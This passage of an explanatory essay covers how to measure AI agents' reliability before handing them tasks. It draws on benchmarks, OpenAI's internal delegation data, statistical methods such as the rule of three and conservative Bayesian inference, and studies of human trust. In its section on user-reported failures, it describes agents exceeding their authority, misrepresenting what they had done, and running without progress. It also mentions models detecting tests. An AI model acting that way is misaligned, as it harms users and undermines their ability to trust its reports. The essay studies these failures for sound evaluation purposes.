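Much of the gap may arise because the estimates are based on different people's working speeds. METR's times are for skilled generalists who are new to the job, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code and the tools, a task listed at 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers as long as 160 minutes. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap with the benchmark-based estimates from 33 times to about 3 for OpenAI, and from 41 to about 4 for Google.

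A gap of three or four times corresponds to six or seven months of progress at METR's latest rate. But that gap assumes an expert advantage of ten times, which is the upper end of the range. With an advantage of three times, the gaps would still be 11 and 14 times. The result also depends on whether OpenAI meant an expert or a competent newcomer, because its September report refers only to the time "a human" would take.

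Ambiguous requests could matter nearly as much. Benchmark designers check that somebody can do each task, but a busy researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the October curve would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would give 44 minutes. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Taken by itself, this seems right, since 44 minutes is still only a twelfth of nine hours.

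Together, however, the two corrections could turn 44 minutes of an expert's time into more than seven hours of a generalist's, which is close to the benchmark-based estimate. Both assumptions are generous, and nobody has shown that either is true at OpenAI. Still, we can't yet use the factor of 33 to measure how far the benchmarks are wrong, because some unknown part of it is a difference in units.

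In a benchmark run, nobody takes over when the agent struggles. In real work, a researcher who sees an agent making no progress may also step in after five minutes. The session then doesn't count as a success without help, even if the agent would have recovered. This would make OpenAI's rates look worse than METR's for the same agent.

Other differences between test tasks and paid work support Naam. Witkin complained that METR's tasks mostly lack difficulties such as serious consequences for mistakes and scarce resources, and a real task may combine several of these. Naam therefore has good reason to say that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can delegate. To support his stronger claim, that the charts are wrong about the speed of progress, he would need a longer record with a stable mix of tasks.

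A specialist who consults METR's chart should convert its time horizons into her own working time. If she works five times as fast as a newcomer, a two-hour horizon corresponds to jobs that take her about 24 minutes. The traveller who books her own flights is much closer to METR's generalist, so she needs a smaller correction, but she still has to allow for websites that are messier than METR's tests.

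### When people choose what to hand over

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that this could account for part of the rise in its success rates. The Rundown AI also says that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

The choice of tasks can also hide an improvement. Suppose that an agent gets better at both easy and hard tasks, and its users respond by giving it more hard ones:

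| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| Overall success | 68% | 60% |

The overall rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68% before the change and 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60% after it. A manager who saw only the last row would think the agent had got worse and might take work away from it, even though it had improved at both kinds of task. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

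To correct for this, the manager can compare the two versions on the same mix of tasks. With the original mix of 80% easy and 20% hard, the new version would succeed on 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of tasks, up from 68%. She needs separate success rates for easy and hard tasks, so her log has to record whether each task was easy or hard, as well as whether it succeeded.

When people learn what a system can't do and stop asking for it, its success rate rises even though the system is no more capable. Suppose an agent consistently succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If its users cut the share of hard tasks from 60% to 20%, its overall success rate rises from 44% to 68%. That improvement has some value, but it comes entirely from the users delegating better.

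Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this problem. Suppose the two-to-four-hour band contained only two kinds of task, inference code with a 25% success rate and run monitoring with a 79% success rate. If monitoring grew from 0% to 39% of the band and neither rate changed, the band's success rate would rise from 25% to 46%, which is nearly as large as the improvement OpenAI reported.

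There is some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. In September OpenAI said that agent use had grown across all kinds of research work since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the November figures. But OpenAI also said that researchers were delegating more higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower success rates within a given kind of work. The models almost certainly improved too, since they did much better on fixed tests over the same months. Working out how much of the doubling from 23% to 46% came from the models would require success rates for each kind of task in both March and October.

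Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Unlike OpenAI's success rate, this percentage includes work that people keep for themselves in the total. But it doesn't show how often delegated work fails, and it relies partly on ratings by Claude.

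The traveller has the same problem with her own records. Her agent's 95% comes from the trips she chose to give it. If she kept the complicated ones for herself, she can't use her log to judge how the agent would do on them, and those are the trips she would hand over next. She could find out by planning a few complicated trips herself and having the agent plan the same trips without permission to pay. A company could do this more systematically by drawing a random sample of all its tasks, including those nobody normally delegates, and testing each new agent on them.

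### Tasks that call for judgement

In its November 2026 evaluation, METR tried to include a little work that is hard to score. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. They also had models score philosophical arguments, and compared the results with human performance. A program can't check the answers to either task, so both test something close to how a senior researcher judges whether a plan or an argument is good.

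Newsroom America, relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. The exact zero deserves some caution because it comes through two news outlets, and "useful" may have been a high standard. It could also be due to chance if there were few designs. If one design in five were useful, a sample of ten would include no useful ones about 11% of the time.

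OpenAI's researchers, who use agents every day, similarly told the company that agents still lack judgement about research, and complained of low-quality output that needs close review. They credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said the company's coding agent had contributed key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

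Developers have a good explanation for the uneven progress. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A rising score on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, even when the same agent does both kinds of work in one project.

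### Tests built from paid work

Researchers have also tried to make benchmarks more like jobs. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At the test's launch, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in about 48% of comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

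The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid projects from freelance marketplaces, including animation, architectural drawings, video editing and game development. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, and half took 11.5 hours or less. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%.

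These scores are too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but they show how much results on two tests of paid work can differ. The tests launched within about a month of each other, with best scores of 48% and 2.5%. The longer projects in the second test explain only part of the gap. If success fell with project length as steeply as on the curve through OpenAI's October rates, going from 7 hours to 29 would lower a 48% success rate to about 26%.

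The rest probably comes from the kind of work and how much the testers prepared it. Many of the freelance projects required agents to produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional models, and some failures were as basic as a corrupt file or a missing part. In *GDPval*, the model gets a detailed brief with the necessary documents attached and answers in one go. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter briefs with less context, and GPT-5 did worse on them. A full brief lets the model skip steps that office workers often have to do themselves, such as working out what the client wants, finding the right file and asking a colleague about an exception.

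A firm using either score should therefore look at the results for tasks that resemble its own. An accountant who always writes full instructions can learn something from the accounting results in *GDPval*. A small studio that produces animations from a client's vague email would learn more from the results on the freelance projects.

### Failures that users report

An agent can also finish a task in a way its user didn't want. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations of how it should carry out a task. The paper excludes cases where the agent wasn't able to solve the problem, so most of the failures it describes come from how agents tend to behave, which capability tests aren't designed to measure.

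Researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read a sample, used a language model to look for anything they had missed, and identified 23 categories of failure in seven groups. These included agents exceeding their authority, misrepresenting what they had done, and using up time and money without making progress. A classifier then found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure.

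That is under 3% of the posts, but this share doesn't measure how often agents fail. Many of the posts don't describe a delegated task, and people are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their files than about one that worked as expected. In a check against human readers, the classifier was nearly always right when it flagged a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures. Mittal and colleagues use the posts to establish which failures occur, and asked 73 experienced users of AI agents how common and serious each one was.

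One of the failures these users had met most often was an agent that kept running without making progress, yet researchers have studied it the least. The fewest users had experienced an agent exposing sensitive information, which researchers have studied much more. Anyone who relied on the research literature to decide what to watch for would therefore be poorly prepared for a common problem.

The users also thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. They were rating written scenarios, so their answers are evidence of what people expect to notice rather than what they catch. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it more noticeable than did those who had only imagined it. But if the users are right, checking an agent's work helps less than it appears to.

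Suppose the traveller's agent makes a mild mistake costing 100 on 9% of trips and a severe one costing 2,000 on 1%. Her check catches 90% of the mild mistakes but only 40% of the severe ones. The share of trips with an uncaught failure falls from 10% to 1.5%, but the average cost of an uncaught failure rises from 290 to 860, because the check removes mostly the cheap ones. If she saves 80 on each successful trip, her delegation threshold is about 91%, not the 78% she would get by using the average cost of all the agent's mistakes. The agent's success rate of 98.5% is still above the threshold, but by a smaller margin than that calculation would suggest.

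Watching everything the agent does would catch more, but it takes time. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a user who supervised most of an agent's actions because it departed from his requests so often, and who found that this took several times longer than doing the work himself. A higher benchmark score would have made no difference to him unless it also meant he could stop watching.

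## How much evidence justifies handing over more, and how much of it survives a change?

Suppose the traveller's agent has booked 50 trips in a row without a mistake, and she is thinking of giving it the contract trips too. The delegation threshold for those trips is 99%, and she can't tell from the streak whether the agent meets it. An agent that failed on 3% of trips would still have about a 22% chance of booking 50 in a row without a mistake.

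Her 50 trips are *failure-free evidence*, a record of runs, scenarios or miles in which nobody saw a failure of the relevant kind. It is easiest to work out how much such a record justifies when the agent never changes.

### The rule of three

Let q be the share of runs on which the agent fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − q)ⁿ. The traveller can't prove that q is small, but she can rule out values of q that would make her clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually take "very unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%, so she solves

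(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Her 50 trips give a bound of about 6%, but she needs 1% for the contract trips.

To reach 1% she needs 299 clean runs, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one run fails, she needs a longer test, in which an agent with a 1% failure rate would fail at most once less than 5% of the time:

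0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ < 0.05.

If the test allows one failure, it needs at least 473 runs, and if it allows two, it needs at least 628. She should choose the length in advance, because extending the test only after a failure gives a poor agent a second chance to pass. An agent that fails on exactly 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, but a 7.6% chance if she extends the test to 473 runs after one failure.

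How much evidence she needs depends on the stakes. She can accept a failure rate of at most (H − c)/L, the saving from a successful delegation divided by the cost of a failure, so she needs about 3L/(H − c) clean runs. For the ordinary trip, which has a success threshold of 80%, she needs 14. She needs about 20 times as many for the contract trip because a failure costs 20 times as much.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. One with a 99.5% success rate comfortably meets the threshold but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. Even at 99.9%, the chance is 74%. A single failure therefore shouldn't persuade her that the agent is below the threshold, although she hasn't yet shown that it is above.

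### What can go wrong with a clean record

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, future tasks have the same mix as past ones, and somebody notices the failures. All three assumptions can easily fail with AI agents.

Suppose the traveller gets her 300 clean runs by having the agent book 30 old trips ten times each. If the agent does much the same thing each time it books the same trip, she has closer to 30 independent runs than 300, and the upper bound is near 10% instead of 1%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks from AI agents that work in a user's digital workspace, allows for this in its margins of error by resampling its 76 source tasks whole, so that all the cases made from one task stay together.

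*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that when test outcomes are dependent, more tests without a failure can also lower confidence in a system. A system whose failures come in clusters can be unreliable overall and still go a very long time without failing. As the failure-free run grows, this explanation can become more probable relative to the explanation that the system is reliable, so an assessor who started with too little confidence may end up with even less. In some scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few, because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

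A clean record is evidence only about the kinds of task it contains. If 15 of the traveller's 300 clean trips involved visa rules, the upper bound for visa trips alone is about 18%. She may be safe handing over more trips of the usual mix, but not a month of visits to countries that require visas.

The threshold applies to failures that get past her check, so she can't count a trip as clean until it is over, even if the confirmation has arrived. She may never discover some failures, such as the agent overpaying or sharing her passport number with the wrong site. If she discovered only 40% of failures, she would need 748 apparently clean runs instead of 299.

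### Evidence that only deployment can provide

Much more evidence is needed when a failure can kill. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour.

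That assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were the same as the human rate, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%. That would take the 100 cars 400 years, and about 96 people would die along the way. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to test a claim about them.

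Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 come close to the 275 million, but Waymo drove them with many versions of its software, and it drove most of them while already carrying paying passengers. No company could have gathered that record before opening its service. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe this problem as circular. Only large-scale deployment can settle whether the cars are safe enough, but a company needs to know that they are safe enough before it can justify large-scale deployment.

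The traveller can gather evidence more easily. Ordinary trips need only 14 clean runs before she delegates them, and after that they add to her record without extra effort. 299 clean ordinary trips could eventually justify delegating the contract trips too, if they are really the same kind of work. A driverless car has no harmless version of its task, because somebody could die on any public road.

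### Letting exposure grow with the record

Engineers often deal with this circularity by starting small and expanding as long as nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast such an expansion can go. They use a *confidence horizon*, which is how much longer the system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They don't try to prove that the long-run accident rate is very low.

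Their simplest version starts with a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it does have one, nobody knows how often it causes an accident. Let u be the chance that the faulty system would have survived its record so far. The chance of an accident during a future period k times as long as the record is then

(1 − P) × u(1 − uᵏ) / (P + (1 − P)u).

The most dangerous system is one that fails at a moderate rate, because one that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next period too. With P at 90% and k at 5, the worst value of u is about 0.7, which gives a 6% chance of an accident. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a P of 92%. A warehouse that starts with 92% confidence in its robots could therefore take two clean months as grounds for ten more.

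The horizon shrinks if the fleet grows, because more machines use up the permitted amount of operation sooner. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. If the factory then adds ten a month, the horizon falls to about 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. For a fleet that grows at a steady rate from the start, one year without an accident justifies about another year and a half of operation.

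A clean record makes up for weak initial confidence only slowly. If P is only 50%, a clean year supports 95% confidence in about ten more clean weeks. Having the same confidence over a period a hundred times as long as the record requires a P of about 95%, so nearly all of that confidence comes from what the engineers believed before they started.

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the machine and its work stay the same, and that a single accident destroys all the confidence it has built up. They think it suits machines with narrow jobs in controlled places, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, but suits driverless cars on public roads only in their earliest stage. A high chance of having no dangerous fault is also hard to defend for a complex system that relies on machine learning. They can replace "no fault" with "a very low failure rate", but that works only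 for short periods. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 trips has about a 10% chance of failing during the next 100, however long its clean record is.

Koopman makes a more basic objection in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argues that relying on accident-free exposure alone puts other road users at undue risk, and he says the same of phased releases of software updates. The mathematics partly supports him. Before the first trip there is no record, so with P at 92% the worst-case chance of an eventual accident is 8%, and pedestrians who never agreed to the trial bear some of that risk. Koopman would instead have developers expand deployment according to the strength of the *safety case*, the whole written argument that the system is safe enough. This protects the public better than counting accident-free miles, provided that somebody other than the developer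 examines the argument.

### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner's way out of the circle, which they call *positive trust balance*, is to accept that a developer will be uncertain when it deploys, and to attach conditions. The developer must test as much as is feasible, follow sound engineering standards, monitor the cars closely once they are on the road, and keep a culture in which people report and fix safety problems. The evidence before deployment has to support a reasonable expectation that the cars will be safe enough, and the evidence afterwards has to reduce the remaining uncertainty.

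To explain why testing leaves so much uncertainty, they describe a hypothetical developer that collects 100 million miles of road data to build its simulations. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of never appearing in that data. If there were 1,000 kinds of such event, around 370 would be missing. Together, the missing ones would occur about once every 270,000 miles, which a large fleet can drive in a day. Running more simulations wouldn't help, because nobody would have known to include these events.

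Monitoring therefore has to pick up more than crashes. Waymo's crash rate, for instance, did not reveal the cars' trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes. Koopman and Wagner want developers to track near misses and other warning signs, which are much more common than deaths and so reveal a problem sooner.

Positive trust balance has no formula for weighing the evidence, so assessors must use their judgement, and two honest ones could disagree about whether the expectation is "reasonable". It also depends on how the developer behaves after getting permission to deploy, when it has commercial reasons to keep going. A company that fails to report its worst crash in full, as Cruise did, breaks the arrangement when the public most needs it. Positive trust balance is less precise about the risk than confidence bootstrapping, but it uses all the evidence, most of which confidence bootstrapping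 ignores.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini (2021) points out that operating experience alone can't give confidence in much longer operation, so assessors need to combine test results with what they knew before. Bayesian statistics is one way to do this. Before the test, an assessor states how likely each possible failure rate seems. This is the *prior*, which the assessor then updates with the results.

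Nobody has detailed beliefs about every possible failure rate. An assessor who picks a convenient curve to represent her beliefs adds assumptions she can't justify, and when the test contains no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires her to specify her beliefs only partly. It gives the lowest confidence in a reliability claim that is consistent with those beliefs and the operating record.

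Suppose the traveller wants to claim that her agent fails on less than 1% of trips. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a method she could apply.

She first states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% confident the agent fails on at most one trip in 1,000. Here θ is her confidence and ε is the maximum failure rate. Many priors are consistent with this statement.

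She then looks for the prior that makes her clean record least reassuring. If the agent is good, the record supports the claim least when the failure rate is exactly ε, the highest rate that still counts as good. If it isn't, the worst case is a failure rate just above b = 1%, because an agent that narrowly misses the claim is the bad agent most likely to produce a clean record. The worst prior therefore puts probability θ on ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above b.

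Finally she updates this prior. After n clean runs, her confidence that the failure rate is below b is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With θ at 90%, this reaches 95% after 83 clean runs. Her initial confidence makes an enormous difference to the result:

| Initial confidence that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 trips | Clean runs for 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1% | Clean runs for a worst-case average failure rate below 1% |
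|---|---|---|
| 10% | 569 | 122 |
| 50% | 326 | 31 |
| 90% | 83 | 4 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's target. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death. One who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's classical figure of 275 million. The classical figure can be too low for a sceptical assessor because it ignores how implausible the claim was to begin with.

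The last column of the table shows how many clean runs bring the expected failure rate below 1%, allowing for the chance that the agent is bad. The delegation threshold depends on this expected rate because it concerns average costs. The worst prior is also different here, since an agent that fails on 20% of trips raises the average more than one that fails on 1%. In the middle row, getting the average below 1% takes 31 clean runs, while 95% confidence takes 326. Somebody who can tolerate an occasional loss can therefore delegate much sooner than somebody who needs to be sure. But the four clean runs in the bottom row are almost no evidence about the agent, so she would mainly be acting on her initial confidence.

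Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior depends on the claim. This prior also doesn't describe what the assessor believes, since it allows only two possible failure rates and nobody thinks an agent must have one or the other. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses the worst prior from one claim to support another will be too optimistic, even though she thinks she is being careful.

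A single failure greatly increases the mileage that conservative Bayesian inference requires. Suppose the cars cause one death and the assessor wants 95% confidence in a rate no higher than 4.12 deaths per billion miles. A standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference, with 90% initial confidence, requires 3.88 billion. Once a death has occurred, the worst prior is one in which a good car would almost never kill anybody, so the death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

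Testing also can't support a claim stricter than ε, no matter how much of it is done. If the traveller's only initial belief concerns a failure rate of one in 1,000, a million trips without a failure won't let her claim a rate of one in 10,000.

This reasoning works only if the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, turned out to be as good as expected. Even expensive systems approved by careful people can fall short. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

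### Keeping or discarding old evidence

When a developer updates a system or moves it somewhere new, the simplest choices are to keep all the old evidence or to discard it all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise both. Keeping everything can make people overconfident, because the system's past success may have depended on conditions that no longer hold. Discarding everything wastes information that was expensive to collect. Koopman and Wagner add that no developer could afford to repeat a full road-testing campaign before every software update.

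A middle course is to assign a probability φ to the system being no worse after the change than before. If φ is 1, old and new runs count equally. If φ is lower, old runs still help, because a good record makes it more likely that the old system was good, and the new one is probably at least as good. The analyst then looks for the worst joint prior over the old and new failure rates.

In an example from August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a driverless car that operates in the same city, with the same software, as winter changes to summer. Dangerous combinations of rain, darkness and traffic make up 14% of winter scenarios but 9% of summer ones, so they set φ at 0.9. They start with 80% confidence that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and want to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 in summer.

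With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, they report a confidence of 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it only to about 0.899. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. More winter driving wouldn't help much, since the confidence levels off in their example.

These figures are rough. The formula for a single setting gives 0.827 for the first one, not 0.844, and the paper omits the proof of its theorem. But the main lesson doesn't depend on the exact figures. Old evidence is still useful when the assessor is fairly sure that conditions have become easier, though much less useful than its volume suggests. If the car had moved from summer to winter, any high value of φ would have been hard to defend.

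### New versions, and a paradox

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work, but Zhao and colleagues had already covered them in 2020. In their example, the old version of a driverless car has driven 69 million miles without a death, the distance its assessor needed to support her claim about it. She wants to make the same claim about the version that replaces it.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
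|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles. With a doubt of 20%, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did, even though its assessor can also use the old version's record. It seems she would do better to ignore that record and start again.

Zhao and colleagues reply that the two cases start from different beliefs. The assessor had 90% confidence in the old version, based on its design and on tests before it went on the road. For the new version, she has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. If engineers checked the new version as thoroughly as the old one, she could have 90% confidence in it directly, and 69 million miles would be enough. An update is therefore much easier to justify with evidence about the new version itself than with only a promise that it is an improvement.

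Another result is harder to accept, which is that more clean runs of the old version can raise the amount of testing the new one needs. Suppose the traveller is 90% confident that her old agent fails at most once in 1,000 trips, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse. To claim with 95% confidence that the new one fails on less than 1% of trips, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives these numbers:

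| Clean runs by the old version | Clean runs needed from the new version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 134 |
| 100 | 85 |
| 300 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 123 |
| 3,000 | 344 |

At first the old record helps, because it makes a bad old version less likely. But as the record grows, it becomes stronger evidence that the old version was practically perfect, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 trips has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, whereas a perfect agent is certain to. A new version can easily be worse than a perfect one, and the worst prior puts all of the traveller's 5% doubt on that case.

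The paradox arises because the traveller has said how likely the new version is to be worse, but not how much worse it might be, so she shouldn't conclude that a good record is bad news. If she can also justify a belief about the new version itself, the worst case becomes less severe. With 90% confidence in the new version on its own merits, she needs only 83 clean runs and no old record. A sensible assessor would work out the answer with and without the old evidence, and be suspicious if the two answers differ a lot.

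### Agents that change every few weeks

If a supplier replaces its agent every six weeks, a single user's record is nearly useless. A traveller who takes two trips a month makes about three with each version, and even if all three are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is 63%. Collecting 299 trips would take her more than 12 years. A company whose staff make 1,000 trips a month would have about 1,400 on each version, enough for an upper bound of roughly 0.2% if they were all clean. Useful live evidence about a short-lived version is therefore available mostly to suppliers and large customers, and smaller users depend on them to share it.

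Retesting an agent is much faster than retesting a car, though, because many copies can be tested at once. For thresholds around 99%, testing the new version from scratch will often be easier than arguing about how much of the old record still counts. At 99.99%, the traveller would need nearly 30,000 runs without a failure, so it becomes worth working out how much of the old evidence still applies.

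The traveller can reuse the same tasks after an update, although the old results no longer apply. A set of old trips, including every one that an earlier version got wrong, is as useful for testing the tenth version as the first. But practice runs stop before the payment, and some models can detect a test. The bound from 299 clean practice runs applies only to practice runs, so the traveller still needs some live trips at low stakes.

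Frequent testing also creates more chances for a bad version to pass. Suppose she tests 13 versions over a year and a half, and each fails on just over 1% of trips. Each has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, so there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one will pass. If earlier versions kept failing and the latest one barely passed, she has good reason to test it again on different trips.

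The supplier's history can help her choose φ. If 18 of its last 20 updates made the agent no worse at her kind of task, 90% seems a natural estimate, but with so few updates the true share could be as low as 72%. The estimate also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones. A small correction to how the agent reads dates might justify a φ of 99%, while a switch to a completely different model might justify a φ of zero.

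Writing down why the old evidence might not apply helps. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for safety arguments about systems that use machine learning, including one for changes over time. They ask assessors to list "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. The traveller's list might include a new model, a redesigned airline website, and a new tool that lets the agent cancel bookings. She can then aim her tests at those doubts instead of repeating the trips that have always gone well.

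Evidence is most likely to survive a change to a system when it concerns a simple part that stays the same. Zhao and colleagues make this point about the safety monitors in driverless cars, which can be simple enough to verify by conventional methods and can stay the same while the rest of the software changes. For the traveller, a similar part is a payment card that declines any charge above 500. The bank can test that limit thoroughly, and the limit works the same way whichever model runs the agent.

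Zhao and colleagues caution that when the main software changes, so do the failures the monitor has to catch, and a monitor that was good at catching the old ones may miss the new ones. The card would still block a single charge of 900 after an update, but it wouldn't stop a new version that paid for such trips in two instalments of 450.

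## Do people revise their trust as machines change?

A traveller whose updated agent completes 299 test trips has good evidence that it is ready for the contract trip. That evidence helps her only if she revises her opinion of the agent and then changes what she delegates. In experiments, people usually adjust their trust in the right direction but often by the wrong amount, and they are poor at telling when the machine itself has changed.

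### Single successes and failures

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) showed 75 people 150 pictures and then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants chose alone, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

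| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell about three times as far after wrong advice as it rose after right advice. When Yang and colleagues compared rounds where the participant's own answers were the same, the drop exceeded the rise by 0.62 and 0.66 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect.

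Much of this asymmetry may be reasonable rather than a bias. An aid that is right 80% of the time is right four times for each time it is wrong, so an accurate estimate of its reliability will stay at 80% only if each failure lowers it four times as much as each success raises it. For an aid that is right 75% of the time, the ratio is three to one, which is close to what participants did. Their average trust after the last round also rose with the aid's reliability, from 57 for the 70% aid to 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The comparison is rough because a trust rating isn't a probability.

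The effect of the final outcome on trust is harder to defend. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave wrong advice, trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the advice but by only 3.7 if they ignored it (0.36 standard deviations). The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. A traveller who spots a wrong date before her agent pays may forgive the mistake because it did no harm. If she is thinking of checking less in future, she should give it as much weight as a mistake she had missed.

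### A run of confident mistakes

People can lose trust in a machine faster when it is wrong but appears confident. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw a simulated AI system's answers to 60 questions, each with a stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents that their judgement was correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up. The researchers collected about 18,000 bets across their experiments, which implies roughly 300 participants.

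For a control group, the stated confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group saw ten such questions, then five answers that were confidently wrong, then 45 more questions on which the confidence was again a good guide. The control group bet an average of 7 cents, and the second group bet 5 cents. The second group also got fewer of its bets right, 78% compared with the control group's 89%.

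In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no statistically clear effect on bets, three lowered them, and five lowered them the most, with no further drop at seven or nine. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five could again judge whether the system was right 90% of the time, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they were still less willing to bet on it, averaging 5.3 cents compared with 6.8.

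The loss lasted until the end of the game, but the game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether a bad week with an agent still matters a year later. Some of the caution was also sensible, because nobody told participants that the fault had gone. In real use, a supplier can tell users when it has fixed a fault.

The mistrust also spread to other kinds of questions. When the confident mistakes were only in maths or only in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that kind of question and 0.5 cents on the other. Similarly, a traveller whose agent confidently gets a visa rule wrong may also begin to doubt the fares it quotes, though less strongly.

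### Half the Bayesian rate

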